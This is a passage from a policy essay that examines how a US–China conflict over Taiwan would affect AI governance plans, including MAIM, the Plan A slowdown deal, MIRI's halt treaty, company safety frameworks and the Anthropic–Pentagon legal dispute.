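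The strikes also make one of the signals MAIM depends on harder to read. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, and they would treat such hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intentions. But after the Gulf strikes, any prudent owner has reasons to add fortifications and backup sites. A Chinese analyst who saw a new bunker in Arizona could not easily tell whether its owner feared drones or was preparing to build superintelligence.

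### MAIM's answer to the Taiwan problem

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want Western countries to build fabs at home to guard against an invasion of Taiwan. That would take years, and Domino Theory warns that in the meantime, moving production to America could make the loss of Taiwan's fabs more tolerable to Washington. Beijing might then expect a weaker American response to an invasion, even though the move would not help China capture a working fab.

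Domestic fabs would also change MAIM. China can now threaten American AI by threatening ships and aircraft around Taiwan. If the United States made and packaged its own accelerators, China would have to hack or attack sites on American soil to get the same effect. Taiwan would become a less attractive target to anyone trying to slow American AI. But China would have fewer options between a cyberattack and a strike on the American homeland, and MAIM's escalation ladder is supposed to provide such options.

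Some RAND researchers would rather make AI infrastructure harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry partly by putting missiles in submarines. These could survive a first strike, so neither side had to fire early for fear of losing everything. A resilient AI industry might similarly reduce the temptation to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

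Resilience should work better than MAIM in a war, because it does not depend on the enemy reading a signal correctly. But it could also frighten a rival, who could no longer stop an AI project through sabotage. Mazarr's assurances are meant to ease that fear, but would be among the first things to lose their value in a war.

### Preventive strikes

CNAS considers what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. It recommends a scenario exercise to study when and how Washington might intervene to stop China, and preparations to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if intervention came too late. The interventions discussed in the public debate range from espionage to military strikes on Chinese data centers. CNAS also wants diplomatic channels with China that include AGI on the agenda.

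A useful exercise would include a case in which the United States and China are already fighting over Taiwan. The political barrier to striking a Chinese data center would be much lower, because American forces might already be hitting targets on the mainland, but the evidence for a strike would probably be worse. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, so officials might not know which stage of the race they were in. They would have to decide whether a guarded data center was close to AGI, helping to aim missiles, or running ordinary commercial software, and a wrong guess could turn a limited war into a nuclear one.

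## How do plans that need a US–China agreement fare?

A war over Taiwan would probably end a US–China agreement on AI, or prevent one. Losing Taiwan's chips would do less harm by itself, and a treaty that halts AI development could work without them. The damage would also depend on when the war happened. A war in 2028 would leave the two countries racing, much as they are now, whereas in a 2034 war they could lose nearly all the computing power their economies had come to rely on.

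### How Plan A would work

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, uses a US–China deal in 2029 to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its lead author, Thomas Larsen, wants AI development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

The deal begins with a count of the world's AI chips. In Hamamoto's account, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their purchases, and chip suppliers declare their sales. Within a year, the governments account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute (about 2,800 H100-equivalents). Investigators can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of smuggling and retired chips. Satellite images help them find half of the missing chips, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to people who hand over the rest.

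Companies stop training new models during the count but keep serving customers with the old ones. Each country installs devices in the other's data centers to detect secret training. Auditors at the chip factories check that every new chip goes to a licensed site, which Alexander calls a "whitesite" in *Introducing Plan A*.

Training resumes in 2030, with nearly all AI research open to the public. Regulators steer companies toward using more compute instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data center but can't take back a published idea. By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field. Governments then hold it at that level for about five years, while researchers and these AIs work out how to make more powerful systems trustworthy. A careful move to superintelligence starts in 2040.

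The new American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada are meant to keep this progress reversible. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a second safeguard, in which each country's new chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. He recommends using both.

Although Plan A is a slowdown, it requires an enormous number of chips. The 0.001% threshold implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029. The story has 60 billion by 2034, over 200 times as many, which means growth of about 2.9-fold a year. Most of those chips would have to come from factories that nobody has built yet, so Taiwan's factories would matter most in the first few years.

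### Two simpler treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone and has drafted a treaty to halt its development. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, far fewer than the leading models of 2023 needed. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move it to a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

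Plan S, the halt described in *AI 2040*, is similar. Companies keep running their existing models, and customers get about twice as much compute because none is used for training. According to Mowshowitz, MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt.

The blog Continuations suggests a slowdown modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which governments declare their nuclear sites and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies the declarations. Governments would likewise declare their largest data centers.

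| Plan and stage | Needs peace? | Needs Taiwan's fabs? | Needs inspectors abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: count chips and pause training | Yes | Only their sales records and access for auditors | Yes |
| Plan A: expand compute, 2030–35 | Yes | Yes, at least at first | Yes |
| Plan A: hold at expert level, 2035–40 | Yes | Little, if other factories exist by then | Yes |
| MIRI's halt | Yes | Only their records and access, while they operate | Yes |
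| Nonproliferation-style slowdown | Yes | No | Yes, probably from an international agency |

All three plans need peace and foreign inspectors, but only Plan A also needs a large supply of new chips.

### A conflict before the deal

If China blockaded Taiwan in 2028, an American president could hardly propose Plan A on schedule a year later. The two governments would first have to restore talks, and their militaries have taken up to two years to resume dialogue after much smaller disputes.

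Kokotajlo has some grounds for hoping that the United States and China could reach an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and soon afterward their officials were planning the war against Germany together. In many, though not most, of the roughly 100 war games the AI Futures Project has run, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI development after something went badly wrong, but often too late.

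The wartime alliance between Washington and Moscow is a poor guide to a conflict over Taiwan, because they were fighting the same enemy. The war games are more relevant, and they suggest that a frightening enough AI accident might bring Washington and Beijing together even after a recent war. But a plan that relies on such an accident is much riskier than one that starts in time.

A war would also change how much each side wanted a deal. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, but that they may come to want a deal once they realize that America's advantage in compute will keep them behind. The loss of Taiwan's factories would erode that advantage over several years, which would give Beijing a reason to wait. The same erosion might make American leaders more eager for a deal.

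A war would also make the chips harder to count. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could ruin an agreement even if both sides wanted one, because the Chinese government can't prove it has declared all its chips if it doesn't know where they are. In a war, armies would commandeer chips and companies might scatter their servers to protect them from missiles. Alexander expects investigators to trace many chips through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, and some of those records could be lost in the fighting.

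Kokotajlo and his coauthors now have a partial fallback. He says it may be better for the United States to regulate its own companies first and approach China later. In August 2026 the team suggested several domestic rules, such as requiring AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. Such rules need no Chinese inspectors, but a government at war would be tempted to drop any that slowed its own AI.

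### A blockade during the negotiations

During 2029, both countries hand over lists of chips and data centers while they work out the rest of the deal. If a blockade began then, each country's military planners would already know where the other's most valuable AI sites were, but neither country would have a finished system for checking what happened inside them. Friedman points out that Plan A still requires each side to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

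Otherwise, if the agreement collapsed at this stage, it would do little lasting damage. Companies could restart their training runs within weeks, and neither country would yet have built data centers for the other to seize. The race would resume after some months.

This exposed period might last longer than the scenario suggests. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary monitoring systems don't exist. Essential work on physical inspections and honest reporting either hasn't started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

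The negotiations themselves could put Taiwan at risk. Kokotajlo expects "horse trading," in which each side adds and removes concessions until both can accept the result. Beijing has already suspended nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan, and it could ask the United States to end those sales. A president who believed that superintelligence might kill everyone would find that request hard to refuse. Taiwan's leaders would anticipate this and have good reason to obstruct the deal unless it protected Taiwan.

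MIRI's halt would be exposed in much the same way. It gathers chips into fewer, monitored sites, which makes them easier both to inspect and to bomb.

### A war after the deal takes effect

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo lists ways the deal might break down, including an unrelated conflict such as "a war over Taiwan or something." Destroying the data centers is therefore meant to work in a war that has nothing to do with AI, as well as in a renewed AI race.

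#### Inspections

Within days of a serious clash, American inspectors would leave China and Chinese inspectors would leave the United States. The monitoring devices could keep running for a while, but each government would suspect that the other's equipment was helping to choose targets.

International inspectors might last longer than inspectors from the United States and China. Iran did suspend cooperation with the IAEA in 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. But the IAEA has kept experts at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022, while Russian forces occupied it. An agency with staff from many countries could perhaps also remain at some data centers during a blockade, which favors the nonproliferation model.

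#### Chip accounting

The list of existing chips would still be accurate on the first day of a war but would soon go out of date. If the stock grows 2.9-fold a year, factories add about 9% to it each month. So one month of production without auditors could leave nine times as many chips untracked as the 1% that investigators failed to trace in 2029.

If the war also cut production by 90%, the unmonitored additions would fall to about 0.9% of the stock in the first month. The list would then stay useful for much longer if neither side moved its old chips, but both would have strong reasons to move them.

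#### Data centers in third countries

In the scenario, if the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize China's data centers in Canada, and China would destroy the chips to keep them out of American hands. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Kokotajlo wants this arrangement to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp."

Kokotajlo illustrates why the new chips must be destroyed by imagining a deal that begins when superintelligence is one year away. If the deal collapsed four years later, the extra chips and research might let a company build superintelligence in a month. Destroying the new chips would prevent most of that speedup, although the published research would remain.

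The economic damage would be immense. Under the agreement, the United States gets 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. In 2034, the American and Chinese shares would total 33 billion H100-equivalents. If the two countries lost everything built since 2029, they would keep less than 1% of that, mostly in chips at least five years old. By then, AIs and robots would be doing much of both countries' work, and the war might have wrecked some of the factories that could make replacements.

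Both governments would know this beforehand, so the scheme could help deter a war. Kokotajlo argues that every year of the deal gives both countries more reason to keep it. But he claims only that Plan A removes most of the AI-related reasons for war. If Chinese leaders believed that Taiwan was about to declare independence, they might go to war despite the loss.

Friedman thinks the scheme could make a crisis more dangerous. Unlike missiles in submarines, data centers in Mongolia would be deliberately easy to reach, so either side might seize or destroy the other's data centers for fear of losing its own first, perhaps because of a false alarm.

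The two locations aren't equally exposed, either. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so Beijing could slow or cut off American data centers there by interfering with supplies and cables, without using troops. That would suit a quarantine of Taiwan, in which China applies pressure in small steps. The United States would need Canada's cooperation to put pressure on Chinese data centers there, and Canadian voters might not have wanted the data centers in the first place. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadians accepting thousands of them, especially if they were put there because Canada is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks this would be manageable if the economics worked.

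Other countries might also end up with most of the world's compute. Kokotajlo describes the arrangement for American and Chinese data centers. If the rest of the world kept its 45% share of compute, it would have about 27 billion H100-equivalents, roughly 100 times the world's stock at the start of the deal. The United States and China would then have a strong motive to seize data centers in countries such as South Korea or India, and the race could continue there.

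MIRI's halt avoids this problem because it never builds up so much compute. If war ended the treaty, both countries would have aging chips and little new research to exploit. But they would have made less progress on safety than under Plan A, which is the main reason Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, prefers it to a halt. If either deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have produced far more useful safety research.

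### Do the authors' odds include a Taiwan war?

Friedman reports an estimated chance of roughly 48% that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland separately puts the risk at 35% to 40% within five years, with wide error bars, and attributes about half of it to each outcome. A Taiwan war that ended the deal would count toward both estimates, but neither Friedman's report nor Lifland's comment gives the share of the risk that comes from war.

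Converting the estimates to yearly risks gives a clue. If *P* is the chance of breakdown over *T* years, the average yearly risk is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

A 48% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6.3% a year. At the middle of Lifland's range, the risk is 9% a year for the first five years, so it must then drop to about 3.6% a year for the ten-year total to be only 48%.

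That allows for only a small risk of war in the second half of the decade. If conflict always ended the deal, the illustrative 4% yearly risk of conflict used earlier would account for all of the later risk, leaving none for elections, cheating or trade disputes. The authors may think the deal would make a war over Taiwan much less likely, or they may have given such a war little weight.

If the 48% leaves out Taiwan altogether, the true risk is considerably higher. Adding an independent 4% yearly risk of a conflict that ends the deal raises the chance of breakdown over ten years to

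1 − 0.52 × 0.96^10 ≈ 65%.

If only half of those conflicts ended the deal, the figure would be about 58%. Either figure would strengthen the case for doing the most important safety work in the first few years.

### Is Taiwan peripheral to the bargain?

Friedman's broadest criticism is that *AI 2040* treats geopolitics as a disturbance around a technical system, when geopolitics would determine whether the system could exist. Friedman calls Taiwan and other third parties, which have leverage over the chip supply, "constitutive of the problem." The scenario's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" assumes that geopolitical conflicts won't obstruct it.

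None of the authors seems to have answered Friedman directly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the two governments would consult other countries from the start, since much of the chip supply chain is outside the United States and China. But he admitted that "we sort of handwave" over how those negotiations would go and how much power each country would get.

Alexander takes these countries less seriously, calling their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary because no other country can do much with AI. That may be true of most countries, but the deal requires auditors inside Taiwan's factories in its first year.

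*AI 2040* does offer Taiwan a share. According to a footnote Hamamoto found, the 45% for the rest of the world would go mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with data centers or chip factories, and the footnote lists Taiwan among the examples. This could be valuable to Taiwan, but Beijing would have to sign an agreement that gave Taiwan a share separate from China's, and the share would not protect the island from attack.

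IAEA inspections in Taiwan offer a precedent for the narrower problem of access. Inspectors have worked there for decades, even though Taiwan isn't a member of the agency and Beijing holds China's seat. They work under agreements that include the United States, and the agency avoids treating Taiwan as a state. A similar arrangement might let an international body audit TSMC. Sending Chinese government auditors into TSMC's factories, as Alexander proposes, would be much harder.

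Friedman is therefore right that Taiwan is central to Plan A, at least in the early years. The inspection problem looks solvable, but Taiwan's security is harder. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited access to declared civilian data centers, and export-control relief that either side could reverse. A Taiwan crisis could interrupt these steps too, but neither country's economy would depend on them.

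### Would a chip shock help?

A sudden loss of chips might seem to help these plans, since they are meant to slow AI down. Losing 90% of new supply for two years could delay AI by 10 to 21 months, and inspectors would have far fewer new chips to track.

Some supporters of a slowdown want to restrict the supply of chips. One contributor to *AI 2040* thinks that heavy limits on the supply of compute might by themselves gain 15 to 30 years. A reader suggested destroying many existing chips, along with the chip factories and their equipment. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, TSMC's engineers wreck their own factory during an invasion, which also ruins China's hopes of dominating AI through compute.

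Unlike a treaty that destroys chip factories everywhere and stops anyone from rebuilding them, a war over Taiwan would destroy only the factories on the island and give every major power a reason to build its own.

The concentration of chip factories in Taiwan would greatly help inspectors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that chip factories are even easier to regulate than the makers of Xanax, a tightly regulated anxiety drug, because there are fewer factories and their owners are bigger. Nearly all high-end accelerators outside China pass through TSMC's packaging plants, where a few teams of auditors could count them.

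After a war, chip production would move to the United States, South Korea, Japan and China. Inspectors could still easily find a dozen or two large factories, but these governments would have built them to be secure in wartime and might be reluctant to let foreigners in. China already makes some of its own AI chips, so the war would also raise the share of production under Beijing's control.

Secret projects are a bigger concern. *AI 2040* estimates that a well-run Chinese effort to hide chips, starting one year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A war could give both governments several years to hide chips, and they could explain the concealment as military secrecy.

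Plan A protects against hidden projects partly by letting the rest of the world's compute outgrow theirs. In 2029, the world would have about 190 times as much compute as a hidden project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. By 2034 it would have 40,000 times as much, so the open projects would be far ahead. If a war stopped the growth in chips, the ratio would stay near 190, while the hidden project could keep improving its algorithms.

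MIRI's proposed halt doesn't rely on outgrowing anyone, so it would lose less from a chip shock. But a hidden project is always more dangerous under a halt, because the open projects aren't advancing. That danger would grow if military laboratories had learned during the war to train good models with few chips.

Whether a shock to chip supply helped these plans would depend largely on its cause. If an earthquake closed Taiwan's factories for a year, AI would slow down while inspectors and diplomats kept working, and both governments might welcome a pause because they would give up less than usual by agreeing to one. A blockade or war would cause a similar shortage, but it would also give both governments reasons to expel inspectors, hide chips and put their best researchers on military projects.

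## How do the safety plans of AI companies fare?

A chip shortage would leave AI companies with less compute for safety research but might give them more time to do it. A war would disrupt their safety plans more, because the government could take control of the chips and decide how to use them. Early in 2026, the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models, then blacklisted the company when it refused. The courts are still deciding whether the blacklisting was legal.

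### Safety frameworks and automated researchers

In 2023, Anthropic released the first company safety framework, a list of dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks, which have served as a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One is AI that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. Another is AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on what its models can do, how it guards against misuse and accidents, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

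Companies also expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research, or research on making AI reliably do what people intend. Engineers would build a model capable enough to do this research but not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. They would run many copies of it, check their work, and use it to train the next model more safely. The plan works only if the company stays at that stage long enough and people can tell good safety research from bad.

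Both plans assume that the company will have spare compute, time for testing, and investors who tolerate delays, and that the government will leave safety decisions to the company. They also assume that the company will keep its foreign staff. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China.

### Who would lose compute first?

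Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 units of compute and expects to have 250 a year later. A war or blockade cuts off 90% of the new chips it expected, so it has 115 instead. The government takes 20 of these, and the company keeps 60 for paying customers. Researchers share the remaining 35 in the same proportions as before.

| Use | Now | Planned in a year | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
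| Paying customers | 50 | 125 | 60 |
| Capability research | 45 | 112.5 | 31.5 |
| Safety research | 5 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Safety research ends up with 30% less compute than it started with and 72% less than planned, even though nobody singled it out for cuts. The company could bring it back to its starting level, though not to the planned level, by moving only 1.5 units of compute from capability research.

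Companies might not put safety research first in a chip shortage. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's main goal was to build an automated alignment researcher. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." The industry's supply of chips was growing fast at the time. In a shortage, customers would still bring in revenue, and investors who had just lost money in a market crash would probably want the company to serve customers first.

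### Would a slower frontier give safety researchers more time?

A chip shortage might help safety because it also delays dangerous models. Suppose a dangerous capability is normally two years away, and a cutoff removes 90% of the world's new chips for those two years. By the earlier estimates, the capability would arrive 10 to 21 months late if progress then returned to its normal speed. The next table shows how many months' worth of safety work, at their normal pace, researchers could finish before it arrived. Without a cutoff, they would finish 24 months' worth.

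| Pace of all research during the cutoff | Delay | Safety work finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 months | 34 months' worth |
| Half | 16 months | 28 months' worth |
| Slows as much as compute growth | 21 months | 24 months' worth |

The longest delay doesn't help safety research, because it occurs only if all research depends heavily on chips, in which case safety research slows down too. Safety researchers benefit when a chip shortage limits the training of bigger models but new ideas continue at close to the normal rate. Even then, they need a fair share of the remaining chips. If capability research continued normally but the safety team worked at less than about 58% of its usual pace during the cutoff, the team would get less done than if there had been no cutoff.

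The effect of a chip shortage also depends on when it happens. Today's safety researchers can write tests, study existing models and look for flaws in their own methods with fairly few chips, so an early shortage would probably help by giving them more time. Once AI systems do most of the safety research, a shortage would reduce the number of AI researchers that can run. Extra time also helps less with some safety work, which can't start until the models it studies exist.

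### A threshold that scarce chips could hide

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026. The company won't count the acceleration test as met if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. It reasons that the forces slowing progress may continue to offset the acceleration from AI.

That reasoning works poorly during a chip cutoff. If automation doubled the pace of progress while the cutoff halved it, progress would look normal. Once the factories reopened, the doubling would appear, perhaps within months. Anthropic's other test is whether its models could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. Scarce chips would make AI labor more expensive, so that test would be harder to meet too.

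Two safeguards depend on this threshold. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model has crossed it and the public risk report has significant redactions. Its promises about when to delay for safety, which also depend on its rivals, apply only to models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could still arrange a review or pause voluntarily. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

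### Clauses about rivals and emergencies

In its original framework, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as PC Gamer reported. The policy now includes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

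An appendix describes how Anthropic's plans depend on its competitors' conduct. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as long as safety requires, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level is being careful, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it says it would strongly consider doing so.

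The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and remain more careful than the other developer.

The clauses address commercial races, but they would also matter in a war. Chinese laboratories would publish less, and American companies would know less about the laboratories' progress and precautions. Both of Anthropic's commitments to delay require good evidence about competitors, so losing that evidence would tend to release the company from them.

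Anthropic's policy has no clause for war or a national emergency. The closest provision lets the company redact risk reports to comply with "national security restrictions." It must disclose that each redaction exists, and outside reviewers normally see the redacted text. But Anthropic may withhold material from reviewers too where the law forbids sharing it, and the law might forbid sharing a great deal in wartime. The company also promises to show its full reports to at least 200 employees. If the government classified the contents, those employees would need security clearances, which foreign citizens can rarely get.

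### What the government could order

The US Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services and require companies to fill defense orders before others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might use the act to monopolize computing power, which would in effect ban the most advanced training runs outside a state project. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

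The government's power to demand priority access to existing models and chips is clearer than its power to order a company to retrain a model without its safeguards or release one before testing was finished. A company that obeyed would have some legal cover, since the act protects firms from damages and penalties for complying with its orders. California's AI law wouldn't prevent a company from weakening its framework, but it requires the company to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

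### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In fall 2025, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI surveillance could do.

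On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

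The Pentagon said that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

#### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios." The Washington Post reported, in an article that appeared in The News, that Claude was embedded in Maven, the military targeting system that Palantir builds, and that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Three people familiar with Maven described its role to the Post.

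The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" and insists that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei didn't know whether Claude had contributed to a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, but said its use hadn't broken Anthropic's rules because a human makes the final decision. In late November, Iran was still accusing the United States of using Claude in war, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026).

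The California court found that Anthropic's limits on military use of its models are purely contractual. The company can't enforce them technically and can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the models, so Amodei had no easy way to find out.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

| Court | What it reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
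| Federal district court, California | The ban across government, the ban on contractors and one supply chain designation | August 27: mostly unlawful |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | A separate designation under a 2018 supply chain law | September 25: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and that officials kept negotiating a contract afterward. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so it wouldn't perform authorized tasks. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that his ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from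 defense work.

The war affected the case directly. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict," according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. No decision had been reported by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree.

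#### How much does the dispute reveal about wartime?

The dispute began months before the war, so the fighting didn't cause it. There is also no public sign that the Pentagon used Claude in Iran for either of the two purposes Anthropic had ruled out. Those limits came from Anthropic's usage policy, which governs what customers do with a model. Nobody asked the company to skip a safety test or to train a model it considered too dangerous.

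However, the same threats would work for those demands. Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and few companies could ignore such a loss while a recession was shrinking their other revenue. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. One company's refusal limits the state very little if a competitor will sell it a similar model.

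The government was also constrained. A March 6 Pentagon memo allowed units to keep using Anthropic's tools past the six-month phase-out where "no viable alternative exists," according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The Pentagon could risk a quarrel with a supplier when the enemy was Iran, but in a war with China, a far stronger enemy, the military might depend even more heavily on one or two models. A company could then bargain harder, but officials would also have a much stronger reason to compel it than to ban it.

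### Crisis plans for a government project

If company limits are easy to override, one alternative is to write the safeguards into a government project from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes how the United States could do this if it took over the development of artificial general intelligence, but takes no position on whether it should. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to block the training of a new model. Both engineers and leaders could call an emergency halt. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

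The proposal also covers automated research. The board would limit how much authority AI systems have, human oversight would increase as these systems sped up the work, and the project would decide in advance which safety problems to give them.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, the proposal includes planning for geopolitical crises. A dedicated division would follow China's progress and write detailed plans for responding to five events: an American pause over a catastrophic risk, a nuclear power's threat to attack the project, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of a model, and an attempted coup by insiders. The division would stay separate from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed some of the project's haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress.

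The list, which isn't meant to be complete, leaves out a blockade of Taiwan, and the only war it includes is one over AI. A government project would cope with a chip shortage better than a company would, because the state could send it chips from elsewhere. It would have more trouble in a war that started for reasons other than AI. The board's veto would rest on a statute instead of a contract, which should make it harder to ignore. But the president would command both the project and the armed forces, and the April order suggests that judges would hesitate to interfere.

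The plan for an American pause would also be hard to carry out in wartime. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the US government to tell China that it has paused, offer evidence China can verify, and begin work on a treaty. During a war over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have to believe that an enemy had voluntarily stopped developing one of its most important technologies, and American officials would have to reveal the pause to a government that might try to exploit it.

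## Should plans state the premise, and what would make them depend on it less?

AI plans that depend on peace, Taiwan's chips or working diplomacy should state this, and a paragraph is usually enough. Storing more fuel in Taiwan and protecting a channel for AI incidents would make every kind of plan a little safer. Moving chip factories out of Taiwan would help more, but probably not much before 2030, and it would make some US–China agreements harder to verify.

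### The case for leaving it out

Every plan leaves most of its assumptions unstated. As Dewar points out in *Assumption-Based Planning*, any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, and most are as safe as the assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow. Listing them all would obscure the proposal. Readers also know that a war would change things, so planners might reasonably treat a plan as conditional by design.

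Dewar says plans should state only the assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan would fail without them) and "vulnerable" (events could plausibly overturn them). For most AI plans, Taiwan's chip supply is both, while the supply of lithography machines from the Netherlands is load-bearing but not very vulnerable.

Stating an assumption can help even if it turns out to be true. In 1987 Dewar's team found that a proposed American military doctrine assumed a lasting lead in long-range weapons. The lead did last, but once the assumption was written down, its drafters added measures to maintain it. In late 2000 Dewar told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The planner was taken aback, and the market fell before the company had finished preparing for a downturn. Dewar is a consultant describing his own successes, and he admits that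 it's hard to count the surprises a method has prevented.

Another defense is that a great-power war would overwhelm every plan alike. That is true of a nuclear war, but smaller conflicts would affect plans very differently. A quarrel over arms sales might only stop talks for a year or two, which would ruin Plan A but barely affect export controls. A four-month blockade would deprive the world of about 4.5 months of AI accelerators, which would harm a plan that needs new chips more than a treaty that halts AI development. People need to know these differences to choose between plans and to judge when to stop relying on the one they follow.

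AI planners have little influence over whether Beijing attacks Taiwan, but they can prepare for an attack. Dewar calls preparing for an assumption's failure a "hedging action," as distinct from a "shaping action," which makes the assumption more likely to hold. AI companies and chip designers also have some influence over where their chips come from. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC moved the opening of its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to hurry.

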